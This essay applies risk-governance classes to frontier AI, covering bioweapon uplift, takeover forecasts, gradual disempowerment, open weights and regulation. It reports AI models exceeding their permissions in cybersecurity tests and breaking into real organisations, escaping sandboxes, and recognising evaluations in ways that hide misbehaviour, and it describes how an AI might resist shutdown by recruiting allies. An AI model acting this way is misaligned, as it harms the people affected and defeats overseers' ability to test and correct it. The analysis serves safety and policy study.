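The evidence on AI and biological weapons consists of question sets, laboratory trials with harmless materials, and forecasts, because nobody can safely test a biological weapon the way AISI tests an attack on a network.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. The model has passed the lower one, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company judges, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of the higher one, at which it would replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Three weeks later, in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result, because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic blocks dangerous biological requests in the versions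 it sells to the general public.

These are a company's ratings of its own products, but independent experts had reached a similar view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted in February that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. It was still unclear how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop novices.

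Two studies show that AI models can outscore virologists on written questions without making novices competent in the laboratory. Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) gave virologists and AI models difficult questions about laboratory problems. The virologists answered 22 per cent correctly in their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 answered 44 per cent. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance easily explains. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about the help that novices can get from AI in 2026.

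In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI matched a top team of virologists on virology questions. Most of the experts expected AI to take years to reach that level, but o3 appeared to have reached it already. Over thirty years, these yearly risks compound to about 9 and 36 per cent. The estimates are informed guesses, since no attack of this size has ever occurred; the anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known biological attack in the United States, killed five people.

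The damage is easier to estimate. The World Health Organization estimates that the covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A known pathogen could do harm on that scale, and nobody knows how much worse a new one might be.

### Loss of control

Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues at full speed.

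A week later he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A steady 10 per cent a year would make 27 per cent over three years, while a coin flip over that period requires about 21 per cent a year. The two statements are compatible because the coin flip assumes maximum speed and he expects much of the risk to come after the first year. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

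Anthropic rates the danger of misalignment in its own models as low. Misalignment means goals or behaviour that depart from what the developers intended. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company kept this rating for its newest model in November. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside that environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

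Christiano and Anthropic can both be right, because Anthropic assesses existing models while Christiano forecasts what the whole industry will build. A low rating today therefore doesn't refute the forecast, and the rating includes no figure that anyone could check later.

In the summer of 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In the most serious series, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network and left its internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

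In four other tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity and found no other case as serious.

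The incidents show that a capable model can go beyond its permissions while working on an ordinary assignment, but neither rate is the probability of losing control. The rate of nine in 43 (21 per cent) comes from one difficult hacking task with a live connection. The rate of four in 481 million (about 1 in 120 million) mostly covers activity in which no such incident could have happened. People could also end every one of these runs.

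Surveys of experts produce much lower figures than Christiano's. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) estimated the chance of extinction alone. The last column shows each answer as a constant yearly risk.

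| Who | Event | Period | Estimate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, at full speed | takeover | 3 years | about 50% | 21% |
| Christiano, one-year estimate | takeover | 1 year | about 10% | 10% |
| AI researchers (median) | extinction or similar loss of power | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | extinction | until 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Superforecasters (median) | extinction | until 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |

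The estimates concern different events, and real risk would hardly be constant, but these differences cannot explain a factor of 200 between Christiano and the median researcher. Timing explains some of the gap, because the surveys are three and four years old and most participants did not foresee how quickly AI would improve. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were gaining some of them. Christiano cites evidence from the preceding months, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

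The remaining disagreement is about whether developers will learn to control far more capable systems in time. Christiano thinks no single method available today has better than even odds of working (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Someone who expects slower progress or better methods can accept all the test results above and still arrive at a low estimate.

### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose influence without any AI system disobeying its instructions. Governments and companies take account of ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. In rich countries, about half of all tax revenue comes from income taxes and social contributions, most of which come from work. If AI does the work more cheaply, every organisation has a reason to use it, and those that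 refuse fall behind their competitors. Each decision to use AI looks sensible, but once institutions no longer need people, they have less reason to serve them.

Whether people would keep their influence depends on whether their votes, property rights and access to courts would survive when most people have no economic bargaining power. There are few historical cases to judge from. Tractors replaced most farm workers without citizens losing their influence, but those workers moved into other jobs, so the state and employers still needed them. States that live on oil revenue rather than taxes tend to be less democratic, although researchers dispute how much of this the oil explains.

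The evidence so far is about jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. In the same year, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear disruption of the labour market as a whole. Neither study measured people's influence. Nobody has defined the point at which people would have lost too much influence, so nobody can estimate the probability of reaching it.

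### Why the estimates are unreliable

The worst outcome of each pathway has never happened, but how reassuring that is depends on the length of the record. About 65 years without an accidental nuclear launch put the yearly risk below about 4.5 per cent. Earlier AI models could not have taken control of anything, so the years without a takeover by them are not evidence of low risk. If only the past year's models are relevant, one year without a takeover is statistically compatible with a yearly risk of up to 95 per cent.

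Developers rely on tests instead, but the models increasingly recognise them. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own audits, it found that in 43 per cent of the transcripts, recognition of a test was connected with a concrete choice the model made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published almost nothing on how recognising tests changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

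Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of situations when it detects no test. If it never recognised tests, the developer would see about 50 cases of misbehaviour in 1,000 tests. If it recognises 96 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 40 can reveal misbehaviour, and the developer would see about 2 cases. The measured rate would be 0.2 per cent, which is 25 times too low. This is a worst case, since a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, but the developer cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether the suspicion caused it.

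Outsiders can check only part of this. In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claims about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

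### How far the harm spreads, and whether anyone can undo it

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them use identical copies of a few models. A flaw in one model is therefore present wherever people use that model. But a company that runs the model on its own computers can correct or withdraw all the copies at once.

The developer loses that option if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download, copy and change the model, and the developer cannot recall it, just as the Australian authorities could not recall their rabbit virus. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), it was the leading open model a month later.

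Moonshot had tried to limit the danger beforehand by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid about a sixth of the gain. Users with the weights can also train the missing skills back in.

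AISI found that open models lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, though it declined to predict whether open models would match the most recent advances. If a similar lag persists, governments have less than a year between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed model and being released in an open one. Theft could shorten that time further. Christiano says that unsophisticated intruders recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

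The damage varies more in how reversible it is than the spread of the models does. A company can usually restore its computers within weeks of an attack, though it cannot make stolen medical records secret again. A new pathogen may circulate permanently. Recovery from a takeover would depend on people regaining power from systems working against them. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that a shutdown might fail because an AI system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public, until most people could not tell whether the AI or the authorities had caused the crisis.

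### How much time there is

The delay between trigger and damage is hours for a cyberattack, weeks for an epidemic, and possibly decades for a gradual loss of influence. For loss of control, it is unclear whether the trigger would be a model's training, its release, or its gaining access to something vital. Forecasters mostly argue about an earlier interval, the time until a sufficiently capable model exists.

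The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continued, a government that took three years to pass a safety law would see about as much progress on such tasks in that time as six years would have brought at the earlier pace.

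That figure is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

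METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace through AI. The two findings are close, because if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of doubling. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on the models it expected rather than those it had.

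Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year if nothing slows development. Others expect it to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance that self-accelerating progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

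### Public concern and fairness

People in the United States have become more worried about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In another Pew study from 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to lead to job losses.

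The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent wanted it developed only after it was proven safe, or not at all, while 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute chose the questions, which may have skewed the exact shares, but the gap between them is very large.

The concern has reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Public opinion on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological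 weapons is harder to gauge because most polls cover AI in general, and neither has so far provoked much protest of its own.

On equity, the benefits of AI are spread more widely than those of most risky technologies because so many people use it, but the risks are spread even more widely. An AI-assisted attack can hit a hospital that doesn't use AI, and a pandemic or a takeover would also harm countries that neither develop the models nor vote on the laws that govern them. Most of the profit goes to a few companies and their investors, and these companies also decide how much risk to take. If people permanently lost their influence, later generations would be harmed without having had a say.

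## Which class frontier AI fits

Like greenhouse gases, frontier AI as a whole does not fit a single class, because its harm pathways differ on the criteria that decide the class. Nobody appears to have published a placement of frontier AI in any of the six classes, so the placements below are new applications of the Council's rules. Neither the Council nor Klinke and Renn have endorsed these placements.

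### What Renn and others have written about AI

Renn has written about AI without assigning it to a risk class. He and his colleague Pia-Johanna Schweizer contributed a chapter to *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?* (Ammon, Dössel and colleagues, 2021), a volume from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences. They treat AI as a tool for spotting "emerging risks", new threats that people know little or nothing about. Such threats often produce weak signals early, and a machine can search far more data for these signals than people can. But it has to learn from examples, which are scarce for risks nobody has discovered yet, so people still have to decide which signals matter.

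Schweizer and Renn give the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 as one example of an emerging risk, which people recognise as potentially important but cannot fully assess. Frontier AI also fits that description, which is close to the Pythia profile, but they do not draw the connection.

Renn's later work does not draw it either. *KI und Arbeitsschutz* (Renn, 2023) is a single page on AI and safety at work. The list of systemic risks in his lecture *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?* (2025) includes climate change, corruption and political extremism, but not AI. *New Challenges for Risk Governance* (Renn, 2025) argues that traditional risk assessment cannot cope with crises that reinforce each other, and proposes a new framework for systemic risks. Renn may therefore no longer consider the six classes the best tool for a technology like AI.

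Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) group AI risks by cause and subject in *The AI Risk Repository*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is closer to the Council's method, because it describes each risk on several dimensions and traces the path from hazard to harm.

Governments tend to prefer a ranking by severity, which *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) calls a ladder. Its example is the German Data Ethics Commission's proposal, which has five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban. A ladder shows how strict a rule should be but not what kind of rule is needed. For example, biological weapons and a gradual loss of influence might both rank near the top, but checks on laboratory orders would do nothing about the second.

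### Misuse and the Cyclops class

The worst kinds of misuse fit the Cyclops class because experts can estimate the maximum damage, but nobody knows how likely it is. An attack on payment systems might cost about $3.5 trillion, and a known pathogen might kill as many people as covid-19 did. Ordinary AI-assisted attacks are certain to continue, so they are not a risk by the Council's definition, though they still call for policing and better software.

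The probability depends on human choices, which makes it hard to estimate. Suppose 100 people in the world would release a pandemic pathogen if they could, one in 1,000 of them acquires the skill in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The yearly risk is then 1 per cent. If AI raises the share with the skill to one in 100, the risk rises to about 10 per cent.

Laboratory trials can measure the change in skill, but not how many people want to kill on this scale, which may change with a war or a new cult. Authorities can still reduce any of the factors without knowing the others, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. As with nuclear early-warning systems, authorities should not wait until researchers have found the probability before taking such measures.

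The main objection to putting frontier AI in the Cyclops class is that its maximum damage may not remain estimable. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons concerns weapons that already exist, whose worst effects experts can roughly estimate. Its higher threshold concerns new weapons, and because nobody knows how much damage those might do, biological misuse above that threshold would be a Pythia risk. Anthropic judges that its models are still below the higher threshold, so the Cyclops class fits for now.

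### Loss of control in the decision tree

"Loss of control" covers very different events. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies the term to systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, systems that resist or get around human oversight, and systems that recursively improve themselves. A permanent takeover meets this definition, and a model that escapes its test environment for an afternoon before someone stops it arguably does too.

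Either event passes the first question in the 2002 tree, because loss of control could spread worldwide and a single extreme value is enough. The later answers decide the class:

| Is the extent of damage known? | Next answer | Class | First strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and it could be catastrophic | The probability is known to be low | Sword of Damocles | reduce the disaster potential |
| Yes, and it could be catastrophic | The probability is unknown | Cyclops | find the probability |
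| No | The harm would be lasting, worldwide and irreversible | Pandora's Box | provide substitutes |
| No | People could recover | Pythia | take precautions and limit the effects |
| Yes, and it is small | The probability is low too, but people react strongly | Medusa | build confidence |

The most important question in classifying an AI takeover is whether the damage is known. It is not, because a takeover might kill most people or leave most of them alive without power. One can argue that the damage is known because nothing could be worse than everybody dying, and Klinke and Renn require only that assessors can estimate the maximum. That reading would make a takeover a Cyclops risk. But "everybody" is the upper limit for any danger that people cannot confine, so naming it requires no knowledge of the particular risk. An engineer who maps the valley below a dam, by contrast, learns how many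 people a breach would threaten.

The advice for the Cyclops class would also be poor, because it would put estimating the probability of harm first. Models increasingly detect developers' tests, and a single real failure might be permanent.

That leaves Pythia and Pandora's Box, with the persistency test and the causal test to choose between them. The evidence for a causal link is mixed:

- In the cybersecurity tests of 2026, models exceeded their permissions and affected real organisations. That link is established, at least for harm that people can stop.
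- No AI system has ever held out against determined efforts to shut it down. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, pairs thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong with cases in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. Such precedents make the danger more credible, but a pattern seen elsewhere may not recur in AI.
- Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) warned of an irreversible loss of control, yet noted that researchers did not agree on how such extreme risks arise.

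It therefore makes sense to divide the pathway by whether people could regain control within weeks. If they could, the causal link is established and the harm is not permanent, so the risk belongs to Pythia under both tests. If they could not, the link is only a credible assumption and the harm is irreversible, so the risk belongs to Pandora's Box under both. Nobody may be able to tell the two cases apart when an incident begins, so an authority should take the Pythia precautions with every highly capable system and look for substitutes for the ones most likely to escape control permanently.

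*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives some support for using the precautionary classes. It reviewed 86 papers and found that gaps in knowledge and difficulty in recognising harm were among the key sources of large-scale AI risk. This finding reflects researchers' concerns rather than how often the feared harms occur.

### Published weights as a Pandora's Box

Releasing a model's weights is the closest thing in AI to opening Pandora's box, because nobody can recall the copies. The copies spread worldwide, and the file lasts as long as somebody keeps one.

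The placement also requires a reasoned suspicion that the model can do serious harm, because something can be everywhere and permanent yet harmless, as argon is. That suspicion is easy to justify for a model that breaks into company networks, but there is no basis for it when a model only translates letters.

The harm must persist as well as the file. A ten-year-old DDT molecule is as toxic as a new one, but a ten-year-old hacking model may be nearly useless, because programmers will have repaired most of the flaws it can find. A published model that helps with biological weapons stays dangerous for much longer than one that helps with cyberattacks, because people cannot update their immune systems the way they update software, and a vaccine against one pathogen does not protect them against the next.

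Publishing weights is better understood as changing the other pathways than as a separate pathway. A model can't be recalled once its weights are published, so biological misuse moves from Cyclops towards Pandora's Box. A useful rule would be to base each release decision on the most persistent harm the model could enable, rather than on its average score on safety tests.

Open models have considerable benefits. Outside researchers can examine them much more thoroughly than closed ones, and countries without a leading developer can run an open model without depending on a foreign company. The Council also valued diversity as protection against unknown harm, and a world that relies on three closed models has little diversity.

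### Ignored warnings and the Cassandra class

An AI takeover fits the formal profile of the Cassandra class less well than it fits the myth. People who warn of a takeover often feel like Cassandra, but the class requires a long delay before the harm, and Paul Christiano fears a takeover within three years. If he is right, the harm is probable, serious and soon, which puts it in the intolerable area. The warnings have also reached the public and Congress, so disbelief is at most part of the problem.

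The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe fits Cassandra much better. It could take decades, each step brings a benefit now, and a government that slowed the process would bear the burden while its successors benefited. In his lecture, Renn notes that people underestimate some systemic risks and tolerate others because they seem inevitable. Tolerating the risk is the greater danger here. A company director may agree that society should not hand every decision to machines, but still hand over the company's decisions because competitors will.

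The placement requires the loss of influence to be probable and the damage fairly well known. Neither is established, so a strict assessor would stop at the question of whether the damage is known and choose Pythia, or Pandora's Box if the loss would be permanent.

Even so, the Cassandra strategies are the most useful for this pathway. Lasting institutions can preserve people's influence in a way that emission rules and emergency teams cannot, for instance through a constitutional rule that certain decisions must stay with elected people. Such a rule is easiest to adopt while governments still depend on citizens for taxes and work. The class is a poor guide if it leads governments to put off the rule until researchers have measured the damage.

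### Why Sword of Damocles does not fit

The case for Damocles is that the damage could be enormous and many forecasters, above all the superforecasters, consider it very unlikely.

But the class requires a probability that is both low and well known, and estimates of the yearly probability of loss of control differ by a factor of at least 2,000. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) remarks that debates about regulating risk are often really about uncertainty, which describes this dispute well.

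Operating experience will not soon settle which class frontier AI fits. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent years of operation without a disaster. Nuclear engineers have about 20,000 reactor-years of experience. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not, so they have to gather much of the evidence again. Running a million copies for a year does not provide a million independent years of evidence, because identical copies share the same faults.

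The first Damocles strategy is still good advice, because keeping a model away from power grid controls limits the damage it can do, however likely it is to misbehave.

### Medusa and the view that AI is a normal technology

Placing AI in the Medusa class would mean that people fear it far more than the evidence warrants. Public concern in the United States is high, films have shown murderous machines for decades, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe. Klinke and Renn worry that officials may ban something harmless to escape a dispute, and that worry also applies to AI.

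*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against drastic measures. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because hospitals, courts and factories adopt new methods slowly. They think people can keep control of AI with familiar means such as audits, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access. They distinguish what a model can do from the power it has, which depends on what people allow it to do.

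They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, so it would be unfair to cite them as saying that the danger is small. In the Council's terms, the causal link may or may not exist, which puts the risk closer to Pandora's Box than to Medusa. They differ from advocates of restriction mainly in their remedy, which is resilience through many separate protections. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands because one failure there could affect everyone.

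Their argument is about adoption rather than ability, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute it. But that progress does expose a weak point. Slow adoption by respectable organisations, such as hospitals that need years to approve a new system, offers little protection against harmful uses, because a criminal can start using the system the same day.

The Medusa class also requires experts to agree that the danger is small. The median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power at 5 per cent, which is not small, and no regulator would accept it for a reactor. The decision tree also excludes Medusa as long as the damage is unknown or could be catastrophic.

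Some narrower fears about AI may belong there, such as the common worry about how much water a chatbot uses to answer a question. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini models used about 0.26 millilitres, or five drops. The figure leaves out the water that power stations use, but even ten times as much would be about half a teaspoon. A large data centre in a dry region can still strain the local water supply, so the small amount used per request does not settle whether such a data centre is harmful.

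### Superintelligence and the intolerable area

Some people think that superintelligence should not have a class, because nobody should build it. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should "close the gates" to human-level general AI and superintelligence, and that developers should build something else. The Sanders–Casar bill would also outlaw superintelligence. Both proposals in effect place superintelligence in the intolerable area.

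One of the Council's conditions for this area is an extreme product of probability and damage. With 8.2 billion people in the world, the expected deaths from extinction through AI are:

- at the superforecasters' yearly risk of 0.005 per cent, about 400,000 a year;
- at the AI experts' 0.04 per cent, about 3.3 million a year.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Meteorites are a more informative comparison, because the Council put them in the intermediate area. If an impact that happens once in 300,000 years killed a quarter of humanity, the expected toll would be about 7,000 deaths a year. Even the superforecasters' estimate for AI is nearly 60 times higher.

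This is a serious argument, but its figures are little more than informed guesses, and the Council itself distrusted averages outside the normal area. It also leaves out the benefits. Nuclear winter has none, whereas a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases. Whether that hope justifies the risk is a question of values, which forecasters cannot answer for everybody else. The Council's rule for the intolerable area at least puts the burden of proof in the right place, because it requires society to agree before anyone takes the risk. A few companies are now taking it without that agreement.

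A ban also has to define clearly what it prohibits. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists, so a law has to rely on signs such as certain abilities or the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Rules based on abilities may cover systems people already use, which is *Reason* magazine's objection to the Sanders–Casar bill.

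Today's models still need to be classified even if superintelligence is placed in the intolerable area, because they remain in use whatever governments decide about their successors.

### What the strategy lists share

The lists of measures for the classes overlap, so much of the argument about which class fits matters less in practice than it seems. For each class, the table shows the highest-ranked strategy under which Klinke and Renn mention each measure in their 1999 tables and text. A dash means that they do not mention the measure for that class.

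| Measure | Damocles | Cyclops | Pythia | Pandora's Box | Cassandra | Medusa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Liability or compensation funds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Substitutes | 1 | – | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| International monitoring or control | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Emergency or contingency management | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

Containment appears for every class except Medusa, but its meaning varies. For Pandora's Box it means limiting where and for how long people release a substance. For Cyclops, the second strategy includes "barriers against dispersion", and the word "containment" appears only under emergency management. A barrier in place before an accident is much more useful than one that a crisis team puts up afterwards, particularly for software that anyone can copy in minutes.

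With that reservation, the overlap is useful because two officials who disagree about whether loss of control is a Cyclops or a Pythia risk can both support containment and argue only about whether research should come first. An official who chooses Medusa has no reason to support containment. Klinke and Renn do say in their text that widespread exposure makes precaution necessary until data confirm that the source is harmless. But their table for Medusa omits this, and a busy authority is more likely to follow the table.

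### Current safety measures as class strategies

Developers and governments already use most of these measures, though they did not take them from the Council.

*Containment* is the most common measure on Pythia's list. Developers run new models in closed test environments, restrict what agents may access, and block dangerous requests. In the incidents of 2026, one configuration error was enough to defeat it. The list also includes duplicate safeguards of different kinds. If a network switch, a monitoring program and a human supervisor must all fail before a model gets out, one wrong setting cannot release it. But the safeguards must be independent of one another, as Fukushima showed.

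*Liability* is patchy. The European Union's revised product liability directive makes producers of software, including AI, liable for defects without proof of fault, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A producer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. This is a large gap for a Pythia risk, because science cannot yet foresee the harm. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

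Insurers have reacted much as the Council predicted for risks whose size is unknown. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A compensation fund that every leading developer pays into according to its safety record would cover some of the losses left uninsured. No fund could compensate anyone for a permanent takeover, so liability is useful for that pathway only if smaller incidents along the way are expensive enough to make companies careful.

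*Pauses* are not on any of the six lists. They correspond to the moratorium in the intolerable area, or to a time limit under containment. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, but no leading developer agreed to one. A company can pause alone while it repairs a fault, but its competitors carry on. By the Council's logic, a pause is worthwhile if people use it to move the risk to a better class, for instance by developing a reliable test for hidden goals, but it only postpones the danger if nobody learns anything in that time.

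*Substitutes* exist for some purposes. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot plan a cyberattack. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays does not need one that can also write malicious software. Substitutes for general agents are harder to find, because customers want them for their generality, just as engineers wanted PCBs for their durability. Moonshot tried to make a safer version of the same product by removing hacking material from its training data, with limited success.

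*Early warning* has improved the most. Government institutes and independent groups test new models, and companies have thresholds that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and California passed a similar law in 2025. Schweizer and Renn recommend "red teams", groups that search for weaknesses and force their colleagues to state their assumptions. AI developers mostly use red teams to attack the model, but they could also use them to challenge the safety argument, for instance the assumption that a model behaves in use as it did in the test.

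*Long-term commitments*, the first Cassandra strategy, are the weakest part. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company in a race, but a commitment that ends when a competitor breaks it gives no protection when it is needed, and only a law or a treaty can bind all the companies at once.

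### The cost of a wrong label

If frontier AI is dangerous, wrongly treating it as a Medusa risk is the most harmful classification mistake, because authorities then offer people explanations and hearings instead of containment and emergency plans. Confusing the other five classes with one another mostly changes the order of the measures.

That alone does not justify every restriction, because unnecessary ones are expensive too. Suppose an international restriction delays useful AI and costs the world $1 trillion. The table shows how much the restriction would have to lower the probability of a disaster to pay for itself, counting only economic losses.

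| Disaster | Approximate loss | Reduction in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on payment systems | $3.5 trillion | 29 percentage points |
| Pandemic on the scale of covid-19 | $14 trillion | 7 percentage points |
| Permanent collapse of the world economy, counted as ten years of output | $1,200 trillion | 0.08 percentage points |

Counting deaths would lower the last two figures considerably. Still, a broad and costly restriction is hard to justify by cyberattacks alone, because better software and backup payment systems are cheaper and also help against attackers who do not use AI. For a permanent catastrophe, a small reduction in probability is enough to justify the restriction. But an authority must have some reason to believe that the restriction achieves that reduction, or the same arithmetic would justify any measure against any imaginable disaster.

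Defenders of precaution often add that a government can lift a needless restriction later, whereas nobody can undo a takeover. But lifting the restriction would not undo all its effects. If it delays by two years a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, 200,000 people die who might have lived.

Restrictions may also worsen another pathway, the gradual loss of influence. If only three licensed companies may run powerful models, fewer criminals have access to them, but those companies and the governments that supervise them gain power over everyone else. An authority that limits access should therefore also limit how licence holders use their position, for instance by giving independent researchers access and by making each licence expire unless the authority renews it in public.

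The people who assign the class also have interests. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* argues that the ranking of risks reflects existing power structures. A developer benefits if officials regard its models as a Medusa risk, or as a Damocles risk that experts have under control. A campaign group gains influence if officials choose Pandora's Box, and an established company may welcome strict rules that keep smaller competitors out. Developers also hold most of the data needed to choose a class. Before an authority accepts a Medusa label for a powerful model, it should require the developer to give independent experts the evidence that the damage is known and small, and it should keep the containment in place until they have checked that evidence.
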